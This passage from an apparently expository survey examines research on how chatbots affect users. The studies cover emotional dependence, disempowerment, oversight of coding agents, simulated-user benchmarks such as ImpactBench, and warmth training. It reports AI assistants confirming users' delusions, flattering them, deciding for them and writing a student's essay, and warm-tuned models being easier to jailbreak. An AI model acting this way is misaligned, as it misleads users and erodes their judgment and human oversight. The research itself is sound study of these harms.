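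OpenAI also invited heavy users and a random sample of other voice users to take a survey, and 4,076 did. The two groups answered similarly. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support more often, which suggests that the automatic labels reflected real differences between users. The survey probably missed many voice users, since it appeared only on the website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

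Logs can't show whether emotional conversations change people or whether people in a particular state seek them out. To investigate this, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a trial in which they asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to daily personal topics, daily impersonal topics or a free choice. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

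The table shows the estimated differences at the end, adjusted for where participants started. The estimates in the two voice columns are also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. The last column gives the regression coefficient for daily time.

| Outcome | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | More daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
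| Socializing with people (0 to 5) | No significant difference | No significant difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Voice looks slightly better than text, but the largest difference is about a tenth of a point. The comparison also adjusts for time spent, so it would miss the harm if voice made people talk longer and talking longer made them more dependent. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one.

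Participants chose how long to talk, so the last column shows a correlation. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialized less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). People who used it more tended to socialize less by the end (−0.217), but use accounted for less than 5% of the variation in that change.

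In both studies, a small number of people used ChatGPT far more than the rest, and these heavy users showed more signs of emotional use. In the trial, the heaviest users also reported more dependence and less socializing. Participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, Phang and colleagues found most signs of emotional use three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones, but in the trial, text conversations had more of them. The results probably differ because people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud. Someone looking only at the logs could easily mistake that choice for an effect of the voice. But nearly 70% of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and the researchers chose the voice for them, so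 the trial's result may not hold for people who pick a voice they like.

All participants used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how using one compares with not using one. On average, people ended the four weeks slightly less lonely and socializing slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Conversations in which users may lose their own judgment

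*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Its lead researcher, Mrinank Sharma, also led the company's 2023 study of sycophancy in preference data.

The paper calls a conversation disempowering if it leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature when they care more about nature, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

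A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. It also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. Two of the rates for severe potential below come from Learn Anthropic's *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement.

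| Type | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The last column also covers conversations with moderate potential, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the rate of severe cases.

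Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. An average over all conversations therefore greatly understates the risk in personal ones.

The assistant most often confirmed what the user already believed and seldom invented facts. In some cases it answered elaborate stories of surveillance with "CONFIRMED". Users then built on each confirmation, and most conversations of this kind escalated. With value judgments, the assistant gave a verdict when people asked whether they or their partner was in the wrong. With actions, it wrote complete messages, sometimes with instructions on when to send them. These conversations resemble the ones Cheng and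 colleagues set up in the laboratory, except that these users chose the topic and kept returning.

The rates are less precise than they look. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating for false beliefs to one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the 0.076% reported. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture, not precise estimates.

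They expect the rates in the last column to be too low, because they could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who sent a message written by Claude and lost a friend over it might never go back to say so. The rates also count conversations, not people. If the problem is as concentrated as emotional use was in the ChatGPT logs, it affects fewer people than the rates suggest, but each of them more often.

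A conversation can also have potential for disempowerment without causing harm. An assistant that tells someone to leave a violent partner has given a moral verdict and a course of action, and it may be right. The researchers accept that deferring to others can be sensible, as when patients defer to doctors, and that safety should come before independence in a crisis. Their measure can't distinguish advice that someone was wise to follow from advice that replaced the person's own judgment.

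### How users rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted a judgment that wasn't theirs, partly because those signs often included regret.

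Users can give a thumbs-down only for harm they notice before leaving the conversation, so these ratings miss false beliefs that users still hold. The extra reward signal in the GPT-4o update was risky partly because it would tend to reward the model for confirming such beliefs.

The ratings have their own weaknesses. People chose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows whether the same users would have rated a more careful reply just as highly.

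Anthropic's training signal was less one-sided than the clicks. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations that might draw out a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They then had Claude write up to 32 replies to each, and picked the one that a standard preference model scored highest. Selecting replies this way made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

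Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or better models may have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell from these records which explanation is right.

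### How people supervise agents

Agents are assistants that carry out tasks in several steps, such as editing files and running commands. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action under its original default settings, according to The Greek Courier's 2026 reprint of Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Each response records whether the user accepted or rejected an action, which chat logs rarely show.

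Claude Code users approve nearly all the actions they are asked to review. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, discusses an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, puts the rate at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that reviewing actions can become a habit. But the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether people read what they approve. If 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% and someone who approves without looking will approve 100%.

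Measuring how many bad actions people accept requires planting some, as in the laboratory experiments on reliance. Anthropic did this with paid testers, according to the developer website Hyrax. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, so their rate of accepting wrong outputs ($R_w$ in the reliance formula) was about 86%. They stopped roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers on someone else's computer have less to lose than programmers whose own files are at stake, so real users may do better. The drop over a session is more worrying, because real users also face long runs of harmless prompts. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

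Anthropic used these results to justify auto mode, in which a program, rather than the user, decides whether to block an action. The program stopped 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%, far more than the testers did, and its rate didn't fall over a session. But the 89% means little without the share of harmless commands the program also blocked, since a program that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic adds that people who adopted auto mode at companies produce about 25% more code submissions, though they chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway.

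People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users can reject one just to ask for something different. The figure still suggests that people are willing to say no when asked about what they want done.

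Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. The newsletter reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all of its own actions about 20% of the time, and over 40% of the time by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, the rate at which users interrupted it rose from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the study. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something seems unusual.

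That would be a sensible way to supervise, but the numbers don't prove that experienced users are more alert. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one, but once they turn off approval, they have to interrupt instead. Interruptions would therefore rise as people switched, even if they noticed the same number of problems. Users with 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may not be typical.

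Reliance on an action is a different problem from reliance on an answer in one important way, because the action takes effect before the user has a chance to think again. A reader can discard a wrong answer the next day, but may not be able to recover deleted files. The reliance formula treats every mistake as equally costly. Suppose instead that approving a harmful action costs $L$ times as much as refusing a good one. A stricter review that lowers acceptance of bad actions by $b$ and of good ones by $a$ is then worthwhile if

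$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{p}{(1-p)L}$$

where $p$ is the share of actions that are good. With $p$ at 99% and equal costs, the review has to reduce bad approvals by 99 points for each point of good approvals it loses. If a harmful action costs 100 times as much, one point for one is enough. This argues for strict checks on actions that are hard to undo. It doesn't argue for asking about every action, because the testers' attention ran out after a few dozen prompts.

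### Access to the records

Only the companies can see these conversations. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study a whole year because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited period. Both companies published the questions they gave to their classifying models, so outsiders can apply them to other conversations, but they can't rerun the analysis on the originals or check whether the company left out an unfavorable result. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands supported a change to a product it sells. Its study of disempowerment and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o brought no such commercial benefit, so commercial interest doesn't explain everything that companies publish.

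Using a model to read the conversations protects users' privacy, but when Claude Opus 4.5 judges whether another Claude model was too quick to validate a user, the two may share the same idea of a reasonable reply. The comparison with human ratings partly guards against this, but only for the conversations people rated. OpenAI's classifiers also covered only conversations in English, so they left out part of the population.

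Logs also don't record what happens after a conversation, but researchers can ask people later, as in the MIT trial. Sharma and colleagues cite two other trials of sustained use, one by Luettgau's team and one by Kirk's, and neither found discernible long-term benefits to well-being. According to the title of Luettgau's paper, people readily followed the AI's personal advice.

Companies already run randomized experiments when they try an update on some users and compare the results. These trials have the comparison group that log studies lack, but they measure clicks and usage. A company could keep that design and ask the same users a month later how lonely they felt or whether they regretted taking the assistant's advice. Phang and colleagues say that users should be informed about any experiment on their emotional well-being and should opt in. They are right, but the people most attached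 to their assistant may be the least willing to let a researcher change it.

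## Turning findings about users into tests and training changes

OpenAI tests many small training changes for each update, and a developer that works this way needs a test it can run on every change. Asking users a month later how an assistant's advice worked out is too slow for this, so researchers have tried to build faster tests from the findings of user studies.

### What a score is supposed to measure

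A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers claim it measures. MMLU, for example, measures how well a model answers exam questions, not how well a person will do with the model's help.

In 2023, HCI researchers Liao and Xiao argued that benchmark tasks resemble real use poorly and that evaluation should narrow the gap between what a model can do and what people need from it. The same year, Weidinger and colleagues surveyed safety tests and found that most scored single replies to prompts written by researchers. They proposed also testing what happens when a person uses the model and how widespread use affects society.

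Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) turned these complaints into a definition in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, which they have since revised. A static test assesses isolated inputs and outputs. An interactive test assesses a conversation over several turns, its effect on the user, or both. The definition doesn't depend on who does the testing, so a panel of people who each rate one reply is running a static test, and a program that plays a user and adapts to each reply is running an interactive one.

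They have three objections to static tests of harm. One is that single-turn tests miss harms that build up. Each reply may look fine while the repeated pattern does harm, or the trouble may start only after several turns. The revised version cites a 2025 study in which models' claims to have feelings or a relationship with the user appeared mostly after the first reply.

Static tests also treat all users as the same person, but models adapt to who the user seems to be. Other studies found that how readily models refuse dangerous requests depends on the user's apparent identity, and that models reply more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English.

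Their last objection is that static tests score the text instead of its effect. A classifier can label a reply manipulative, but the label doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. Answering this objection requires recruiting people, whereas a developer can answer the other two by writing longer scripts and varying the imagined user.

To connect a model's text to its effects on users, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend writing out a causal chain before running an experiment. The chain goes from a property of the model to its behavior, then to what the user thinks or feels, and finally to what the user does. For sycophancy, training on approval might lead the model to give affirming replies, which make users feel they are in the right, so they don't apologize. Researchers can then vary the replies and measure whether users feel in the right and whether they apologize. They can measure feelings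 with established questionnaires, such as one for regret about a decision. For actions, they can record whether people follow the advice or disclose personal information when the model asks for it.

The chain can also save money because, once an experiment with people has shown that a behavior has an effect, developers can count the behavior automatically and use the count as a stand-in for the effect.

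Such a check holds only for the kind of conversation in the experiment. Naveed and Fain's personas differed enormously on automatic tests of sycophancy, but not significantly in how often people changed their views on policy after talking to them. Cheng and colleagues, however, found large effects in conversations about a personal conflict. The same automatic score would therefore be a useful warning for one use of an assistant and nearly irrelevant for another. Training can also make the score a worse predictor of the effect on users, because a model can learn to avoid the behavior that the test counts and still have the same effect in some other way.

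### Simulated users

A developer could avoid recruiting people by having one language model play the user while another plays the assistant. Chang and colleagues built such a simulator from their MMLU conversations. They gave GPT-4o a question and asked it to write the first message a person would send. After each reply from the assistant, GPT-4o either wrote another message or submitted an answer.

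They then fine-tuned the simulator (trained it further) on real people's conversations about 237 of the questions. For each of the other 159, the simulator held ten conversations with each assistant. The table shows how well several methods predicted which of these questions real people would get right.

| Method of prediction | Correlation, GPT-4o users | Correlation, Llama users | Average error, in points |
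|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one letter | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 and 40 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 and 20 |
| Simulated user, instructions only | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 and 23 |
| Simulated user, after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 and 17 |

Training the simulator raised the correlation by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. But the untrained simulator did worse than letting the model answer in free text with no simulated user, which takes much less compute. Compared with that simpler method, the trained simulator's correlation was 14 points higher for GPT-4o and only 4 points higher for Llama.

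Some of the remaining error is noise in the human figures, because the main study had only seven or eight conversations per question and model. If 70% of people get a question right, the share correct in a sample of eight will be off by about 13 points on average, so even a perfect simulator would look inaccurate. A more serious limit is that the simulator learned from conversations with the same two assistants it was tested on. Developers would want it to predict how people will do with a model nobody has used yet, and the experiment doesn't show that it can.

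Bean and colleagues got worse results with simulated patients. They told GPT-4o that it was a patient without medical knowledge, gave it one of their ten scenarios, and had it consult the same three assistants that their human participants had used. They also told it to use lay language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms.

| | Models alone | Simulated patients | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
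| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

Conversation made the simulated patients less accurate at naming conditions, though the drop was smaller than for real people. It did not make them less accurate at choosing a course of action. Their scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing a course of action, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and for two of the three assistants the margin of error included no relationship. For naming conditions, there was no relationship with any assistant.

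The two studies suggest several reasons why simulators fail. A simulated patient has the full scenario in its prompt and can restate it accurately, while people forget a symptom or don't think it matters. Telling a simulated patient to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove the knowledge, so it can still recognize the right suggestion among wrong ones. Ten conversations with one simulator are also less varied than conversations with ten people. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Before training, Chang and colleagues' simulator also failed to reproduce people's mistakes, and it produced far too many questions that every simulated user got right.

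Training on real conversations corrects part of this, but it requires the data that the simulator was supposed to replace, and it may teach the simulator to imitate an average user. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that simulations flatten and misrepresent marginalized groups, whom safety tests should also cover.

Simulated users are easier to defend when a test measures how the assistant responds to a given kind of pressure, because they only have to apply that pressure. They also allow tests that would be wrong to run on people, such as conversations with a teenager in crisis.

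### ImpactBench and simpler automatic tests

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) built the largest test of this kind, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They collected criteria from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks and had a language model, with human reviewers, turn them into 809 metrics. Each metric describes one behavior, which is desirable in 460 cases, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and undesirable in the other 349, such as trying to prolong the conversation. A model passes a metric by showing the behavior if it is desirable or avoiding it if it is undesirable.

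For every metric, a model wrote three situations and adapted each to a teenage and an adult user. In one example, a learner asks the assistant to choose between a design course and a programming course. On the third turn, the learner mentions that the enrollment deadline is close. The assistant passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the options. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users for up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the transcripts. Testing ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

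| Subject | Showed the desirable behavior | Avoided the undesirable behavior |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The low scores on learning fit the experiments in which people did worse after losing access to their assistant. In one transcript, a simulated student pressed Claude Sonnet 5 until it wrote a whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". Models' scores varied much more for avoiding undesirable behaviors (29.8% to 68.4%) than for showing desirable ones (59.2% to 75.1%), so the avoidance scores would be more useful to a buyer comparing assistants.

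These percentages come from simulated users who were told to provoke a failure and to change tactics if the assistant resisted, so, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say, they aren't rates of misconduct in ordinary use. Reviewers judged that 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant. All ten models failed every metric for undesirable behavior on one benchmark, which tested whether they intruded on users' planning. The researchers want to audit that benchmark before blaming the models, which is sensible because a rubric that marks almost any advice as an intrusion would give the same result.

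The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases. That figure appears to cover only the four metrics that several experts rated, which at nine conversations each would mean 30 of 36 cases. On those metrics, two experts agreed with each other between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the metric. When the researchers ran the judge three times on the same 240 conversations, its verdict changed at least once in 17.5% of them. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, though such errors partly cancel out over thousands of conversations.

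The models that ran the test were also among the ten it ranked. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, came second on the desirable behaviors, just behind GPT-5.6 Terra from the same family, and the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 5, came third. They may have ranked high because they are good models, but language models can also favor text that resembles their own. Rerunning the judgments with a judge from another company would show how much this matters.

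The experts' disagreements are partly about values. When a simulated user weighing a job offer in another city demanded a definite answer, Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." ImpactBench counts this as a failure because the model made the decision for the user, but plenty of people would give a friend the same answer if the friend insisted. The researchers also describe their metrics as proxies, and say that passing one on agency doesn't show that any user became more independent.

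A test can also be automatic without a simulated user or a rubric. Naveed and Fain's count of how often a model clears both sides of blame in a conflict needs only two prompts per conflict. But it misses a model that sides with the narrator only when the narrator sounds upset, unless the testers include upset narrators.

### Measuring harmful help

Everything so far concerns harm to the user. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply the same argument to users who want to harm others. Developers test whether a model will produce dangerous text, but the text matters only if it lets someone do what they couldn't do with a search engine and a library. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring that difference, which they call harmful capability uplift, as a ratio:

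$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people with ordinary tools}}$$

A value of 1 means the model adds nothing. They also want every trial to test the model alone, so that researchers can tell whether people contributed anything or just passed on its output. To measure this, they suggest a second ratio, $S$, which divides the performance of people with the model by the better of two results, people alone or the model alone.

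Two of these authors, Vaccaro and Almaatouq, also worked on the 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations, and the ratios work just as well for harmless tasks. Applied to the medical trials, they give:

| Trial | $U$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students at Marburg | 2.4 | 1.08 |
| Mostly kidney specialists | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Public, naming a condition (Bean and colleagues) | about 0.7 | under 0.4 |

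The models in the Oxford trial were very good at naming conditions on their own but had an uplift below 1. A safety test of the models alone would have overestimated what they let the public do. A determined attacker, though, would probably work harder than a paid volunteer and so get more of the model's knowledge out of it.

The ratio $U$ is 5 whether success rises from 1% to 5% or from 20% to 100%, but the second rise is far more dangerous. If nobody succeeds without the model, $U$ is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest scrutiny. But in a trial with eight people per group, a baseline of zero could easily be due to chance. Reporting the two success rates next to the ratio would help with both problems.

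Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that missing a real effect is a worse mistake in these trials than announcing one that isn't there, which is the error behavioral scientists normally guard against most carefully. They therefore recommend making a trial large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. That seems too high, because a trial just large enough to detect a fivefold increase could miss a doubling, which is about what developers have been reporting.

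Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they have to use safe tasks that resemble dangerous ones and show that performance on the safe tasks predicts performance on the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by features such as the expertise and materials it requires, and trusting a safe task as a proxy only for tasks with similar features. They illustrate this with an example that uses invented values.

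Their proposal for speed is to predict uplift from ordinary benchmark scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

The weights would come from past trials. A developer could then estimate a new version's uplift from its scores, and run a trial with people only as a spot check or when the estimate crossed a threshold. This is a sound way to divide the work, but the data it needs barely exist. The published trials that Vaccaro and colleagues list give nine ratios from five studies on different tasks, too few to estimate more than a weight or two. Evidence from harmless tasks isn't encouraging either, since exam scores in the Oxford trial were largely uncorrelated with how participants did.

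### Training a model to be warmer

Developers increasingly train assistants to sound warm, and people who like an assistant may not notice what else the training changed. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested for such changes in five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They rewrote the assistant's replies in 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, and fine-tuned the models on the result. They compared each model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

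The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task, and the warm versions did worse on all four. The researchers also added to each question a sentence in which the user mentioned a feeling, a relationship with the assistant or how much was at stake, or suggested a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
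| Only the question | 7 |
| Admiration for the assistant, or deference to it | 5 |
| A wrong answer that the user believed | 11 |
| Sadness | 12 |
| An emotion and a wrong answer | 12 |

The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points. These averages are lower, so that range presumably describes particular models and conditions. The version published in 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, keeps the range but has a more cautious title.

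Several checks point to warmth as the cause. When two of the models were trained on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and concise, their error rates rose by no more than 3 points or fell by up to 13. The warm replies were shorter, but the error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. Instructing two models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

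Scores on MMLU and a standard mathematics benchmark barely moved, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who looked only at those scores would have seen nothing wrong with the other four models. The researchers found the errors with fixed questions and an answer key, so benchmarks can detect them. Benchmark writers can adapt existing questions with little work. Adding "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France tests for sycophancy, and adding that the user feels sad tests whether the model's accuracy depends on the user's mood.

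It is unclear whether warmth must have this drawback. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak (trick into producing what they should refuse). These findings can both be true if warm models still refuse blunt requests but give in to clever ones. Cheung and Yang ask whether the cause is empathy itself or the way researchers construct the training data. They rewrite the user's messages to be disagreeable and pair them with warm replies that calm the situation down. The idea seems to be that a model trained to be kind only to pleasant people may learn that kindness means going along with them.

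These experiments show how a property of the model changes its behavior, but they don't show whether people believe a warm assistant's mistakes more readily than a neutral one's. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with friendly greetings found only a small average effect on reliance, though a greeting exposes users to much less warmth than a whole conversation in a sympathetic tone.

### What developers have adopted

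Developers use trials with people mainly for the most extreme risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have published trials of whether a model helps people plan biological attacks or similar harm, several of them in system cards, the reports companies issue with new models. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine such evaluations. Four don't give the number of participants, and only one released its data. Anthropic's results for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons also show how unstable the numbers are. Its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a statistically significant ratio of 2.1, but its card for the next generation reported 1.5 for the same model, which wasn't significant.

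OpenAI made the clearest commitment on everyday harms when it promised, after the GPT-4o rollback, to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It is hard to tell from such a promise what a company will do with a bad result. Ibrahim and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, say that outsiders can't see well enough how laboratories or governments use evaluations when they make decisions. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want developers to run tests like theirs before each release and train on the failures. That would improve the scores, but it would also reward the model for learning the test, so somebody would have to keep checking the scores against results with people.

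### The case for benchmarks

The cost of user studies is a fairly weak argument for relying on benchmarks. The Oxford trial paid 1,298 people £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and ChatBench's main study paid 650 people base payments totaling $3,250. Study design and the doctors' time must have cost far more, but a company that trains large models could afford all of it.

The better argument against relying on trials with people is that they are slow. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, after newer models had replaced all three they tested. Vaccaro and colleagues, who want more trials with people, concede that running a full trial at every stage could halt development.

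Trials also need many people to detect small differences. If users answer 70% of questions correctly with one version of an assistant and 75% with the next, a developer needs about 1,250 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and more if each person answers several questions. The developer would have to repeat the trial for every training change it wanted to judge separately, whereas it can run a benchmark with thousands of questions overnight.

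Benchmarks are also easier to repeat and compare than trials with people. Every model gets the same questions, and an outsider with access to the model can rerun them years later. Two trials may differ in who took part, what the control group could use and how the researchers explained the task, so it is hard to tell whether a new model is better than an old one. Tests such as ImpactBench lack part of this advantage because their results depend on which models play the user and the judge, and will change if a company withdraws either.

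A repeatable test can still be invalid. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% came with any statistical test of their properties, and about a fifth had no definition of what they were meant to measure. Nearly all had some weakness in construct validity. Designers could fix many of these problems without recruiting users.

Trials with people and automatic scores can make up for each other's weaknesses if developers run the trials first. A trial can establish which scores track what happens to users, and for which tasks. Developers can then run those scores on every training change and hold a new trial when a model, its users or its purpose has changed enough that the old one may no longer apply. It is hard to tell when that has happened, because the scores alone don't show whether they still track what happens to users.
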